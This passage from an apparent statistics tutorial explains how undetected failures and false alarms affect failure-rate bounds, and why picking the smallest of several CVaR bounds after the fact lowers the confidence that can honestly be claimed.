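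This correction works only if the known failures are as easy to detect as the failures in the test. If the judge never recognizes a certain kind of failure, and the 50 examples don't include that kind, the corrected bound can be too low by any factor. False alarms are less dangerous for the upper bound, since they only raise it. But they invalidate the lower bound that contradicted the one-in-a-million claim, because all four reported failures could be false alarms.

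### Choosing the method after seeing the result

For a failure count at a fixed threshold, Clopper–Pearson always gives the lowest of the standard bounds, so a tester gains nothing by trying the others. For other quantities, which bound is lowest can depend on the data.

Suppose the team computes three upper bounds on the CVaR of the worst tenth: 0.237 from the KL form, 0.295 from DKW and 0.319 from the simple formula. It then reports the smallest "with 95% confidence". Each method is wrong at most 5% of the time, but the smallest bound is wrong whenever any of the three is, which can happen up to 15% of the time. The team can therefore claim only 85% confidence.

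If the team had chosen the KL form before the test, it could report the same 0.237 with 95% confidence, because choosing the bound in advance gives the procedure a lower error rate. Alternatively, the team can plan to compute all three bounds, give each a third of the allowed error probability, and report the smallest, which is 0.240.

If the team wants to try ten cutoffs in the KL method and report the best result, it should likewise list them beforehand and use $\delta/10$ for each. At $\delta/10$, the cutoff of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.243.
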